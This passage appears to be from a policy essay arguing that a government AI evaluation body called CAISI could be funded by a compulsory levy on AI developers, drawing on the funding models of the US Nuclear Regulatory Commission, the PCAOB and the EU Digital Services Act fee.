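Governments can charge an industry a compulsory levy to pay for the people who supervise it. None of the commitments under the Accord includes a levy. IFP's full version of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, or $14 million for each of the six signatories if they split it equally. The total is about 0.01% of the combined annual sales of Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia alone, which are around $800 billion.

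The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the operator. It recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, partly by charging them more than $300 per hour of staff time. AI evaluators inside companies could work the same way, as public employees whose salaries are covered by a fee that the companies must pay and can't negotiate.

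But the nuclear regulator still needs Congress to approve its budget every year. If CAISI had the same arrangement, a stopgap spending law could stop it from hiring even while companies were paying its fees. The PCAOB avoids this problem because financial regulators, rather than Congress, approve its budget. It is a non-profit corporation funded by fees from listed companies and brokers, and its 2025 budget was about $400 million. It isn't tied to the civil service pay scale, so some of its board members have earned over $500,000. An AI evaluation body set up the same way could come much closer to matching company salaries.

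The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The fee can't exceed 0.05% of a platform's worldwide annual profit, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. That would be a bad rule for AI, because some developers have made very large losses while building the most capable models. A fee based on sales, or on the computing power used in training, would be harder to avoid. In 2025 an EU court annulled the Digital Services Act fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation in the wrong kind of legal act, but gave it time to correct this. The AI Act has no similar fee, so the AI Office competes with the Commission's other priorities for money.

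A regulator funded by an industry may come to depend on that industry. The risk is greatest if companies can choose how much to pay or which regulator to use, as they currently can with private evaluators. A charge fixed by law mostly avoids this risk. A flat fee could also hurt small developers, but the government could exempt companies below a certain size, since the duties that need the most evaluators apply to a handful of large companies.

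A levy can raise money much faster than evaluators can be trained, so part of it should pay for training. At IFP's cost per post, a tenth of an $84 million levy would fund about 18 senior evaluators. If each had to supervise four trainees, 72 people could be learning the work at once. That is twice as many as needed to put a team of six in every company that signed the Accord. The trainees' pay would cost extra.
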